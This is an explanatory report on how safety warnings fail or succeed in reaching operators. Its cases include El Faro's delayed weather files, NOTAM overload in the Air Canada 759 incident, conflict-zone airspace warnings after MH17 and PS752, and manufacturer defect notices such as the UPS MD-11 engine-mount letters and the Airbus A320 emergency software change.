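The file the captain downloaded at 04:45 on 1 October had been available since 23:04 the night before. Its storm data matched an advisory that the satellite terminal had received at 16:54 the previous afternoon, almost 12 hours before the download. About half of that delay came from the vendor's process, and the rest came from the time the file waited to be downloaded. Even if he had downloaded the file at 23:04, its data would have been older than the advisory printed on the bridge at 22:53.

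At 04:47, two minutes after the download, the terminal received a current advisory. It placed the centre of the hurricane 11 nautical miles south-east of the ship. (Later analysis put the distance at about 28, so the newest information was not exact either.)

At 05:03 the captain said they were getting "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". He compared this to five GPS receivers giving five different positions. The NTSB concluded that he most likely did not realise that the satellite text was newer. Giving some weight to each source makes sense when instruments disagree because of random error, but an old forecast adds almost nothing to a newer one from the same forecasters.

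The age of the data mattered more than usual because Joaquin kept moving farther south-west and becoming stronger than forecast. The forecast scheduled for 11:00 on 30 September misplaced the storm's 08:00 position the next day by 62 nautical miles and put its wind speed 30 knots too low. In the forecast twelve hours later, the errors were 25 nautical miles and 5 knots. The old files therefore tended to make the captain's planned route look safer than it was.

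The Coast Guard's separate inquiry found that neither the captain nor the deck officers knew about the delay built into BVS, or that one file had repeated an old storm track (conclusions reproduced in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*). The ship's operator, TOTE, had not formally trained them to use the program.

### The updates that nobody requested

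The vendor already offered an email update, about half an hour after each main file, that put the latest hurricane advisory on the captain's map. Users had to request these updates, and El Faro's crew never did.

The BVS manual may have been partly to blame. One section said that updates had to be specifically requested, but another suggested that the four scheduled emails would already contain the most recent data. A reader who relied on the second section would have had no reason to request an update.

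An update might have helped most on the afternoon of 30 September. The captain's 17:47 download showed the 10:53 advisory, but an update would have given him the one issued at 16:49. He and the chief mate made another small course change at about 19:00, when they could still have diverted through the Bahamas. An update sent at about 23:30 would have been less useful, because he would probably have left it unopened along with the main file.

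The hurricane centre also issued intermediate advisories between the main ones when storm watches or warnings were in force for land. In one, issued at 07:39 on 30 September, it announced that Joaquin had become a hurricane. The satellite service did not broadcast intermediate advisories, and the next main advisory reached El Faro at 10:57, more than three hours later.

The crew could probably have obtained intermediate advisories through FTPmail, a National Weather Service system that answers email requests with forecasts. TOTE's operations manual mentioned FTPmail as a source of weather charts, but investigators found no messages between the ship and FTPmail from 1 September until the sinking.

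The main advisories contained little to show mariners that they could request intermediate ones. Each gave a time for the "next advisory", but that time did not account for intermediate advisories, according to the NTSB safety alert *Tropical Cyclone Information for Mariners*. An officer who took the stated time literally would have waited six hours.

The most important intermediate advisory may have been the one issued at 01:31 on 1 October, which Weener (2018) describes in *Examination of Reports on the El Faro Marine Casualty*, the NTSB's testimony to Congress. The advisory reported that the storm had continued south-west over the previous three hours. At 01:20, the second mate had telephoned the captain to suggest turning south at 02:00, and he had told her to keep to the planned course. If the satellite service had carried the advisory as quickly as it carried the main ones, she would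 have had it before the proposed turn. By 02:47 she was telling the seaman on watch that they were "pretty much committed now".

### Enough information, but no change of course

The NTSB nevertheless found that El Faro was receiving enough weather information for the captain to choose a safe route. Shortly after 23:00, the third mate worked out, using only the satellite text, that the ship would be 22 nautical miles from the storm's centre at 04:00. He telephoned the captain twice and suggested turning south. The captain did not come to the bridge or change course.

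The finding weakens any claim that push delivery would have saved the ship, because the broadcast arrived and an officer understood it and warned the captain.

Delivery still affected who had which information. The current text went to the bridge, while the graphical files went to the captain's email. He was away from the bridge from about 20:00 until 04:09, so the newest text could reach him only through officers who were reluctant to press him. On El Yunque, the vendor sent the graphical files to both the captain and the bridge. This would have made it easier for El Faro's officers to compare the two sources earlier, although the map would still have been six hours behind.

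The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the captain did not do enough to avoid the hurricane, did not use the most current weather information, and was late in deciding to assemble the crew. It also blamed weak oversight by TOTE and poor teamwork on the bridge, including the captain giving too little weight to his officers' suggestions. Water entered through an open hatch and probably through a broken pipe, the engine shut down, and the ship had only open lifeboats.

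Better weather delivery would not have fixed the problems with the hatch or the lifeboats. A current map might have kept the ship away from the storm, but there is no way to test this. The NTSB offered other explanations for the captain's decision. He expected the storm to turn north and may have noticed only the evidence that fitted this expectation. He had also survived severe storms in Alaska and the North Atlantic, which may have made him overconfident. The recorder picked up only the bridge end of his telephone calls, so his reasons remain partly guesswork.

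One accident also cannot show how often officers prefer a clear old map to current text. Investigators study ships that sink, but rarely those whose crews read the same broadcast and turned away. The loss of El Faro does show that an experienced captain can rely on the clearer source without knowing its age, even with a newer one a few steps away, which is a good reason to design for the problem.

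### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB called for changes to weather services in June 2017, six months before it settled the cause of the sinking. The NTSB (2017) had found that established broadcasts did not always carry critical information about tropical storms. Marine Link's *El Faro Investigators Call for Better Weather Forecasting* (2017) lists its ten recommendations, several of which would move information from pull to push or subscription:

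- The National Weather Service should arrange for satellites to broadcast intermediate advisories as soon as it issues them.
- It should issue a bulletin midway between the main advisories for every tropical storm or hurricane in its area, which would include storms that threaten only ships.
- It should add hurricane graphics to FTPmail and let users schedule automatic deliveries.
- The Coast Guard should broadcast both main and intermediate advisories by NAVTEX and long-range radio.

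The recommendations are consistent with the later finding that El Faro had enough information, because another ship might have to decide whether to turn in the hours between main advisories without an officer who had already worked out the danger.

The safety alert advised crews on interim precautions, above all checking when any weather information was generated. This is sensible, but it depends on a busy officer remembering to check. A map that prominently displayed the age of its storm data, and a warning when a newer advisory existed, would be more reliable.

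Progress was slow at first. In April 2018, Dinh-Zarr told a Senate committee that two recommendations on improving hurricane forecasts were still open, although NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had related work planned or under way (*Are We Ready for the Next Hurricane Season*, 2018).

That October, the US Congress' *Save Our Seas Act of 2018* (2018) gave the head of the Coast Guard a year to seek negotiations at the IMO on amending SOLAS. The amendment would require ships to receive timely graphical forecasts and, where available, intermediate advisories, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. But the law required the Coast Guard only to seek talks, and other countries would have had to agree to the amendment. The SOLAS changes now planned for 2028 are separate and deal with which satellite services must carry safety information.

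NAVTEX radio broadcasts were one of the channels that the NTSB wanted the Coast Guard to use more. But in 2019 the Coast Guard proposed to end them and send the same information by satellite, as Allen (2019) told users of the weather service in *Notifying of Users of the Opportunity to Submit Comments*. The Coast Guard was still running NAVTEX in 2025, despite failing transmitters.

The National Weather Service now lists NAVTEX, high-frequency radio text, and the satellite services SafetyNET and SafetyCast as channels for its marine forecasts and warnings. Ships have more ways to receive its broadcasts, but it remains unclear whether they include the intermediate advisories.

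A government task force set up after the El Faro sinking and another storm incident recommended displaying weather information directly on ships' electronic charts (U.S. Committee on the Marine Transportation System, *Maritime Transportation Extreme Weather Task Force*, 2018). The S-124 format is meant to do the same for navigational warnings.

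## Why do flight crews and airlines miss warnings that have been published?

Before a flight, an airline crew gets dozens of notices, many of them irrelevant, and has to find the ones that matter. In 2017 an Air Canada crew received notice of a closed runway twice and still came within about 20 feet of hitting an airliner on a taxiway. Warnings about war zones have a different problem, because the governments that know most about the danger often keep that information secret.

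### From the airport to the cockpit

A NOTAM (originally "notice to airmen") tells pilots about a temporary change or hazard, such as a closed runway, a broken light or a new crane. It usually starts with whoever is responsible for what has changed. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reminds airport operators that they must report outages promptly by NOTAM. The text uses capital letters and contractions that date from the teleprinter, such as "CL LGT U/S" for "centreline lights out of service".

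The FAA's system has more than 12,000 users worldwide, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Deploys Brand New ‘Notice to Airmen’* (2025). A private pilot looks up the notices for the route before take-off, which is pull delivery. An airline collects the notices and pushes them to its crews in a flight release, a package that also contains the route and the weather. The pilots still have to search the package, so they do much of the same work as in pull delivery.

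Before descending, pilots get ATIS, a summary of the weather, the runways in use and the current notices at their destination. They can listen to it on the radio or receive it as text in the cockpit. The Air Canada crew had to request the text version, so it was pull delivery even though it arrived as a message. Controllers' calls are push delivery. A controller can tell an approaching crew about a closed runway, but pilots mainly rely on NOTAMs and ATIS to learn of closures, according to the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight* (2018), the report on the Air Canada incident.

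### Two notices about one runway

Air Canada flight 759 left Toronto for San Francisco on the evening of 7 July 2017 with 140 people on board. San Francisco's runways 28L and 28R lie side by side, and the airport was closing 28L for construction from 23:00. The flight was due to land on 28R.

The closure notice was on page 8 of a 27-page flight release. Its key words were in bold and "NEW" was in red, but it came after 14 less urgent notices, six of them about cranes, as AIN's *Notams on the Cusp of Finally Getting Fixed* (2025) points out. The first officer gave the notices a "quick scan" and could not recall seeing it. The captain said he had seen it. A month after the incident, he added that the pilots had discussed the closure at the gate but had not emphasized it much because they expected to land before it began.

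The crew was scheduled to land at 23:03, three minutes after the closure. They knew at the gate that they would leave late, and they took off about 49 minutes behind schedule. The delay meant the closure would certainly affect them, but the NTSB found no evidence that they reconsidered the notice.

At about 23:21 the crew received the ATIS text, 14 unbroken lines of capitals with the closure split across lines 8 and 9. Both pilots remembered reviewing the message, but neither remembered the closure.

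The pilots therefore expected to see two lit runways and to land on the right-hand one. Because 28L was dark, they mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway to the right of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The captain noticed lights across what he thought was his runway and had the first officer check with the tower, and the controller correctly replied that 28R was clear.

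The crew of the second airliner in the queue switched on their landing lights as a warning. The Air Canada pilots abandoned the landing after they had passed over the first airliner at about 100 feet. The Air Canada aircraft sank to about 60 feet over the second airliner, clearing its tail by an estimated 10 to 20 feet.

### A notice in the middle of a list

The NTSB concluded that neither document conveyed how important the closure was or helped the pilots remember it. People tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. They also scan for what they already think is relevant, so unimportant notices make an important one easier to miss. In NASA's database of voluntary reports by aviation staff, the NTSB found several cases since 2010 in which crews strayed from their altitude or course and cited the formatting of information as a related problem.

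The presentation of the notices was only part of the explanation. The NTSB included the crew's ineffective review of the notices in its statement of probable cause, and listed Air Canada's presentation of them as a contributing factor. Fatigue was another contributing factor, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. The pilots also had not tuned a radio aid that would have shown them they were off to one side of the runway.

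A Delta crew who landed four minutes earlier did use such an aid. Their captain told investigators that the lights had given him, too, the impression that the taxiway could be a runway. The flashing X that marked the closed runway faced aircraft approaching 28L, and neither crew saw it. A check on the aircraft's position can therefore protect a crew whether or not they have taken in the notice.

Later flights overwrote Air Canada's cockpit voice recording, so the pilots' memories are the only evidence of what they said about the closure.

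### Seven years with a recommendation open

In September 2018 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene experts on how people take in information, publish guidance on organising and prioritising notices, and work with airlines to put the guidance into practice. AIN reported in March 2025 that the recommendation was still open. Bruce Landsberg, who was the NTSB's vice chairman when it made the recommendation, received three private briefings from the FAA in 2019 and 2020 and told AIN that essentially nothing came of them.

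The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-67*, on a bill that followed the recommendation, describes NOTAMs as difficult for pilots to read, understand and retain. A 2023 law led to a task force of officials and industry representatives, which finished its report in January 2025. Its 41 recommendations included using plain English, letting users sort and filter notices, and moving notices about tower lights into a separate service. The task force believed that carrying out the recommendations would satisfy the NTSB.

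The Air Canada first officer told investigators that he used to circle important items on paper flight releases, but the airline had recently moved to tablets, on which he could not do this. Air Canada has since added a way to highlight items and make notes.

Canada's air navigation company, NAV CANADA, went further than the US in how it presents notices. After a 2018 incident at Baie-Comeau, Quebec, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A21-01* called on the company to publish diagrams of closures alongside the notices. The Board rated NAV CANADA's response fully satisfactory in March 2024 and closed the file.

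### Four million notices and the fear of blame

US issuers publish more than 4 million NOTAMs a year, or about 11,000 a day. Each pilot receives at most a tiny fraction of them, but that can still be far too many. *NTSB Chairman Calls Notams 'Garbage'* (Trautvetter, 2018) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the system "messed up" at the hearing on the Air Canada incident. He read out a notice from the crew's package that barred aircraft with a wingspan of more than 214 feet from certain taxiways in Toronto. The notice did not apply to the crew's A320, which has a wingspan of little more than half that.

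In a statement attached to the NTSB report, Landsberg blamed the volume of notices on fear of legal liability rather than operational need. He wrote that this fear leads the system to list every notice that could affect a flight, even in the most unlikely circumstances. Pilots then take the blame when they miss one. He also pointed to an official FAA web page of temporary flight restrictions, which carried instructions for pilots not to use it for planning and to telephone for the latest information.

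The incentives make his charge plausible. An issuer may have to answer for an accident after leaving out a notice, but loses almost nothing by adding an unnecessary one, because it is the readers who have to sort through it. But Landsberg was giving an opinion, and the NTSB made no finding about issuers' motives. Some of the excess also consists of notices that nobody has cancelled. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, counted 34,733 NOTAMs in force worldwide on 1 July 2023 and estimated that removing old and obsolete ones would cut the total by 20%.

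A notice that is useless to one pilot can matter to another. Landsberg argued that most pilots don't need to know about obstacles a few hundred feet high near an airport, but he made an exception for helicopters. A complete public record is therefore useful, but sending a large part of it to every crew causes the same alert overload seen in medicine.

Airlines know which aircraft a crew is flying, where it is going and when it should arrive, so they can filter notices far better than the issuer can. In 2023 OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, brought together 300 people for five days to design software that tags, summarises and sorts NOTAMs, putting the important ones first and moving those of little use to an appendix. Software that also compared each closure with the latest arrival time could have moved the San Francisco notice to the top as soon as flight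 759 was running late.

If sorting software ranks a notice too low, the crew may never read it, and the airline or software company may take the blame that issuers now avoid. Keeping low-ranked notices in an appendix helps only if someone reads it.

### The 2023 outage and the new system

On 11 January 2023 the FAA stopped all domestic departures because the NOTAM system had failed overnight. The stop lasted from 7:15 to 8:50 a.m. Eastern time, but airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and nearly 10,000 ran late (Droscher, 2026, *Today's FAA ground stop is only the 6th nationwide shutdown in US*). According to the FAA, a contractor had accidentally deleted files while trying to resynchronize the main database and its backup. Further outages caused delays in February and March 2025.

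Pilots may ignore many NOTAMs, but without the NOTAM list nobody could tell which flights faced a serious hazard. Pull delivery fails for all users at once when the only authoritative record is unavailable.

The FAA began running a replacement, the NOTAM Management Service, for a small group of users in September 2025. It moved the remaining users to it early on 18 April 2026 and shut down the older of its two existing systems. Before the switch, NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, told its members they shouldn't notice any difference.

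| | Before | After the April 2026 switch |
|---|---|---|
| Main system | Built in 1985, on outdated hardware | Cloud-based and designed to keep running when parts fail |
| Data for airlines and app makers | Prone to outages | Exchanged almost in real time |
| Format | Capitals and contractions | The same |
| Finding the relevant notices | Left to airlines, apps and pilots | The same |

The new system can support clearer layouts later, but in May 2026 the FAA had not yet detailed any changes to formatting or filtering, according to AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul*. In September 2025 the FAA had expected to finish the whole transition by late spring 2026, ahead of an earlier estimate of 2027. MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026) reports that the second old system was instead due to close later in 2026, which would leave a single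 official source.

The switch should make a repeat of the 2023 failure less likely, but it does little for a crew like that of flight 759, who had the notice and did not take it in. It also could not have prevented the nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026, which lasted about four hours. A telecommunications failure at air traffic control centres caused that stop, according to WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026).

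### Who knows about the missiles?

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Until then, airlines had generally assumed that open airspace was safe. The Dutch Safety Board investigated why the aircraft was flying over a war zone, and returned to the subject in *Flying over conflict zones* (2019) and *Safe flight routes* (2021).

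A country at war controls its own airspace and is best placed to close it or to publish a warning, but few do either. The 2019 report found that only Ukraine had restricted flights over a conflict on its territory. ICAO could have pressed other countries to act, but considered this inappropriate because they are sovereign.

The intelligence services of other countries hold much of the remaining information and have reasons to protect their sources. Airlines get some of it from their own governments and supplement it with news reports, commercial analysts and contacts at other airlines. In a survey by the Dutch Safety Board, 29 of 36 airlines said they had access to information from their national intelligence services. Only 5 of 12 governments said they shared threat information with airlines based elsewhere. The sample is small, and the airlines that replied may be better informed than most.

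### The repository that ran out of warnings

In April 2015 ICAO opened an online repository where governments could post warnings about conflict zones anywhere in the world. Some governments were uneasy from the start about one country publishing warnings about another's airspace. Others doubted that ICAO could verify the warnings. ICAO therefore agreed to send each warning first to the country it concerned, which had 72 hours to respond.

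Governments posted several warnings at first, but new postings then stalled. In March 2017 ICAO turned the repository into a page of links to governments' own websites. Few governments supplied links, and ICAO decided to close the page at the end of that year. ICAO argued that airlines no longer needed the page, and a survey of airlines found that they had enough alternatives.

The repository gave airlines one place to look, which solved a problem with pull delivery. But it gave governments no new reason to disclose what they knew, and disclosure was politically awkward. The 72-hour check also made the repository a poor channel for warnings in a fast-moving crisis.

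Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, publish warnings about foreign airspace. They often use NOTAMs, which airlines in other countries can also read. These warnings present the same difficulties as in the San Francisco case. The Dutch Safety Board noted that a conflict warning has no distinctive format, marks the danger area by coordinates instead of a map, and may reach the crew among several pages of other notices.

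### What the European bulletins added

After MH17, European governments began meeting to pool their intelligence and agree on how dangerous each conflict zone was. When they rate the risk as high, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes a Conflict Zone Information Bulletin. This gives airlines a risk assessment based on more than one country's sources, which helps those in countries with small intelligence services. Anyone can read the bulletins on EASA's website. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also distributes them to its members, so many airlines don't have to check the website.

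The bulletins usually leave out the reasoning behind the advice. Airlines told the Dutch Safety Board that they need this background to make their own decisions, and the best way to get it is through a good relationship with their countries' intelligence services. In the Netherlands, a 2016 agreement set up a group in which officials and airlines discuss secret information. The group met nine times in the year to June 2018 and shared urgent news by email or telephone when secrecy rules allowed.

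EASA also has a push channel for emergencies. It sends rapid alerts to a contact in each member state, who passes them to the country's airlines. In April 2018 it used this channel to warn of possible air strikes on Syria.

Even so, the Dutch Safety Board found in 2019 that these arrangements worked better for long wars than for sudden ones. Scheduled meetings cannot keep up with a conflict that changes overnight. In such conflicts, airlines turned to contacts at other airlines or in government, but they could share only what confidentiality and trust allowed. One airline alliance kept a list of the areas its members avoided, but members had to ask the airline concerned for its reasons. A small airline may have few of the contacts that a large one can maintain.

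### Iran, January 2020

The Iranian crisis tested these arrangements within a year. Tensions rose sharply after an attack killed an Iranian general on 2 January 2020. Late on 7 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two American airbases in Iraq. A few hours later, an Iranian missile shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

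Iran had not closed its airspace or published a NOTAM about the conflict. ICAO's new rule requiring countries to issue NOTAMs about conflicts on their territory was not due to take effect until November 2020. No other country had advised against flying over Iran before the ballistic missile launch. EASA could not issue bulletins fast enough for such a crisis because it first had to consult the European Commission and the member states.

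Dutch airlines' group of experts, though, had shared timely information about Iran's missiles, the growing tension and the possibility of retaliation, so slow delivery was not the airlines' main obstacle. KLM thought a missile was unlikely to hit an airliner at cruising altitude by accident. KLM and Transavia kept flying over Iraq and eastern Iran until the ballistic missile launch.

The Dutch Safety Board traced the decision to keep flying to how airlines assess risk, which is by weighing how likely an event is against how bad it would be. Nobody can estimate the likelihood well while a conflict is escalating, so airlines tend to treat a disaster as improbable until someone opens fire. The Board argued that airlines should temporarily stop flying over a conflict zone once a catastrophe is conceivable and the course of the conflict is uncertain.

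An airline's decision to reroute a flight can depend on its estimate of the risk. Suppose that a detour costs $10,000 and that the loss of an aircraft with 200 people would cost $2 billion. If the chance of a hit is one in a million per flight, the expected loss is $2,000, which is too low to justify the detour, but at one in 100,000 it is $20,000, which is high enough. An airline that finds the two estimates equally believable should average them, which gives $11,000 and justifies the detour. If it gives the higher estimate only a 10% chance of being right, the weighted average is $3,800, and it keeps to the original route.

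Allowing for uncertainty therefore favours caution without always requiring it. The Board's rule is stricter because it would put possible impact ahead of likelihood. It would cause more detours and cancellations during crises that pass without incident, and the Board acknowledged that such decisions affect an airline's finances and competitiveness. However, the rule would not require a numerical estimate of likelihood, which nobody can supply.

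### Changes since the Iranian crisis

In 2021 the Dutch Safety Board called for European bulletins that are faster and better suited to airlines' needs, and for international criteria on when a country should close its airspace. It also asked the Dutch government to consider advising airlines and, as a last resort, banning flights. At the time, the government gave airlines information but no advice, and had no legal power to impose a ban. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada could ban their own airlines from foreign airspace.

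In March 2022 EASA launched an online platform where experts can continuously exchange information on conflict zones, according to Avion Tourism (2022). EASA moderates the discussions and keeps the platform closed to outsiders. This gives members an organised alternative to telephoning people they know, but it still depends on them being willing to share.

Dutch airlines had become more willing to change their routes since MH17, but in 2026 the government still lacked the power to ground them, according to a Dutch press report summarised by the news aggregator Avi-Go. It was uncertain whether the push for international rules on closing airspace would gain support beyond the Netherlands.

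## When does a manufacturer's warning make airlines act?

An aircraft defect lasts until somebody repairs it, unlike a runway closure, which usually ends within days. Manufacturers generally know which airlines fly their aircraft and can write to all of them, so reaching them is less of a problem than reaching customers in a product recall. Whether an airline acts depends more on how serious the manufacturer thinks the defect is, what the airline is told about the danger, and whether a regulator orders a repair.

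In November 2025 a UPS cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after an engine mount broke. UPS had reviewed two letters about failures in that mount but left its inspection schedule unchanged. Later the same month, airlines modified nearly 6,000 Airbus aircraft in about three days.

### From service letter to emergency directive

Manufacturers issue the lower grades of defect notice, and aviation regulators issue the binding ones.

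| Notice | Issuer | How recipients get it | Must they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service letter | Manufacturer | Sent to operators | No |
| Service bulletin | Manufacturer | Sent to operators, and often free online | Depends on the type of operation, unless a directive includes it |
| Alert service bulletin | Manufacturer | The same, but marked as urgent | The same |
| Urgent operator message | Manufacturer | Sent to operators, who may have to acknowledge it | The same, though a directive may follow within hours |
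| Airworthiness directive | Regulator | Published, with email subscription | Yes, even if they have not read it |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | Regulator | Sent to all known owners and operators | Yes, once they receive it, and everyone after publication |

Service letters usually just give information, while bulletins cover inspections, repairs and improvements. According to the FAA's *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023), manufacturers mark bulletins about serious safety problems with words such as "Mandatory" or "Alert" in big red letters. These labels have no legal force of their own, so a private owner in the United States may ignore a "mandatory" bulletin unless the FAA has included it in an airworthiness directive.

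The FAA warns owners not to ignore manufacturers' bulletins, and gives the example of a Cessna that ran out of fuel and crashed in July 2017. The manufacturer had issued a mandatory bulletin calling for regular checks of the fuel gauges, but the maintenance logbooks contained no evidence that anyone had done them.

For very urgent problems, Airbus sends operators a short message instead of a full bulletin. It introduced these messages in the days of the telex, as Airbus' *Service Information Letter* (1996) describes. Airbus also printed its alert bulletins on light blue paper so that operators would recognise them at once.

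An ordinary airworthiness directive combines pull delivery with a legal duty. The FAA publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official daily journal. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, anyone who flies an aircraft that does not meet a directive is breaking the law. Owners therefore have a reason to check for notices they don't yet know about. Most pull systems give them no such reason. Owners can also subscribe by aircraft model to have the FAA email them each new directive within minutes of posting it.

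Emergency directives depend on push delivery for their legal force. The FAA sends them to all known owners and operators, but they bind only those who receive them, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. The FAA then publishes the same requirements, normally within 30 days, to bind everyone else.

Because the duty starts on receipt, the FAA needs to know who has received the directive. The FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/TSpec/LOA A447, Emergency Airworthiness Directive Notification* (2016), which has since expired, required each airline to name a contact, with a 24-hour telephone number where possible. The airline confirmed receipt by replying to the FAA's email. Many smaller operators got their directives by post and did not have to reply.

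### How a defect gets its grade

Manufacturers must tell the FAA about failures and defects in their products. The FAA issues a directive only if it finds that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal first and takes public comments, but it can skip that step when the danger is immediate.

Few of Boeing's reports to the FAA lead to directives. Boeing sends about 4,000 a year under their joint safety programme, according to testimony in Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those, or 2.5% to 5%, lead to directives.

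A strict filter protects airlines from overload. If every potential safety issue led to a directive, Boeing's reports alone would produce 20 to 40 times as many directives, and airlines would have the same trouble sorting them that pilots have with NOTAMs. But the filter works only if the people grading a defect judge the danger correctly.

### The 737 MAX alert that did not work

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A cockpit alert is meant to come on when their readings differ. In 2017, soon after it began delivering the aircraft, Boeing learned that the alert did not work on some of them. It did not tell the FAA until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, according to *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Seek Answers About Delayed Notice* (Rick Larsen's office, 2019), a press release about a congressional investigation.

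Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, was also concerned about how long Boeing had taken to tell its customers. The investigators had information suggesting that Boeing put off the software fix in November 2017 until 2020, and brought it forward only after the crash. Larsen questioned Boeing's decision not to class the alert as critical to safety.

Neither push nor pull delivery could help the airlines until Boeing disclosed the defect. Even a service letter would have let them warn pilots, long before the software fix was ready, that the absence of an alert did not mean the sensors agreed.

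It is much less certain that a notice would have prevented the Lion Air crash or the Ethiopian Airlines crash that followed in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. In both, false readings from one sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. A working alert might have helped the pilots identify the fault sooner, but it would not have stopped the software.

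### Two letters about an engine mount

The MD-11, a jet now used for cargo, has one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. A structure called a pylon attaches each wing engine to the wing. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a round steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing fastens them to the wing. The bearing helps spread the load evenly across the lugs. Cracks could start in a grease groove in the bearing's outer ring and eventually split the ring in two.

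Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's designer, in 1997. It received its first report of a split ring in 2002, when an operator also found a bent lug. In September 2007 a maintenance company found another split ring and a cracked lug. A Boeing review board concluded that this was "not a safety issue". It reasoned that the second lug would hold if the first failed, and that mechanics would find any damage during regular inspections.

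In May 2008 Boeing sent operators a service letter in which it mentioned only one failure and told them that existing inspections were sufficient. Over the next nine months it received three more reports, one about a UPS aircraft and another about a deformed lug. In February 2011 it sent a revised letter covering four failures on three aircraft. Aviation Week & Space Technology found that Boeing had left the lug damage out of both letters.

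In the 2011 letter, Boeing told operators that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Boeing recommended a new bearing without the groove only when an old one needed replacing, and did not prohibit operators from fitting another of the old type.

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville for Honolulu when both lugs on its left pylon broke, and the engine and pylon came off the wing. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet before it crashed into an industrial area, killing the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The broken bearing appeared to be of the old design.

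### What UPS did with the letters

UPS received and reviewed both letters. It added the 2008 revisions to its maintenance manual, but after the 2011 letter it decided that it didn't need to do anything further, according to Insurance Journal.

Much of the dispute since then concerns two Boeing documents. Mechanics follow the maintenance manual when they carry out an inspection, and airlines use the Maintenance Planning Document to decide which inspections to require and how often. Boeing added a check for a protruding bearing to the manual but never revised the planning document. UPS says it took this to mean that its existing schedule was enough, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). Boeing replies that its documents are recommendations and that operators are responsible for maintaining their aircraft.

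The warning also failed to reach some of the people who worked on the aircraft. A notice to an airline helps only if the airline turns it into a task for mechanics. One mechanic at the company that maintained UPS's MD-11s told investigators that he had never heard of the 2011 letter. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports the maintenance company's statement that UPS required its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure.

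David Springer, a senior UPS engineer, told an NTSB hearing in May 2026 that the letters made the problem sound "almost benign". He thought UPS would have asked different questions if it had known about the damage to the lugs, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and UPS already knew that a bearing on one of its own aircraft had failed. But the FAA's Melanie Violette made a similar point about the regulator, testifying that news of the cracked lug never entered the formal safety process and that the decision might have been different if it had.

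The people assessing the danger also had an incomplete count of failures. The NTSB found that ten had occurred before the crash. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four. Only two were reported to both, and one was reported to neither. FAA officials testified that four reports over several years would not have been enough to reveal a trend.

The grade stayed low as more failures occurred. UPS says it heard nothing more from Boeing about the bearings after 2011, although operators found three more failures from June 2020 onwards. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to let MD-11s make more flights before they needed certain advanced structural checks, which covered parts including the lugs. The FAA agreed to raise the threshold from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights.

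The new inspection might not have found the fault even if UPS had adopted it. Mechanics were to look for a ring that had split and moved outwards, but UPS argues that testimony at the hearing showed a bearing could fail without visible movement. UPS also says the aircraft's records contained no sign of such movement, but that argument is weak if, as the maintenance company says, UPS had not asked mechanics to look for it.

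The NTSB had not published its final report by early December 2026, so there is no official finding yet on the cause or on how much each company contributed. LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reported that the investigation was still under way at the first anniversary of the crash. In July, ABC News reported that the final report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

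### Three hours' work before the next flight

Airbus handled a defect in its A320 family differently. An A320 had briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The weakness was in one version of the software for a computer that moves control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up or down, hard enough to overstress the airframe.

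On 28 November 2025, Airbus sent operators an urgent message, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). Airbus told them to return to the previous software, or fit computers that already had it, before the next flight, and estimated the work at three hours per aircraft. It listed the affected configurations and part numbers so each airline could identify which of its aircraft needed the change. Operators had to acknowledge the message and report back within a week of finishing the work.

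Airbus also told operators that it expected European regulators to make the work compulsory that day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) did so, and took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, about 32 hours after Airbus signed its message. From then on, an affected aircraft could not fly until the work was done, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do it.

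The FAA sent its own emergency directive to all known US owners and operators on 28 November. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 US aircraft. The FAA estimated that about 550 of them might need the change, with labour costing $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total, excluding parts. For owners who had missed the original notice, the directive became binding only on 6 January 2026, 39 days after the FAA first sent it, and without push delivery that delay would have applied to everyone.

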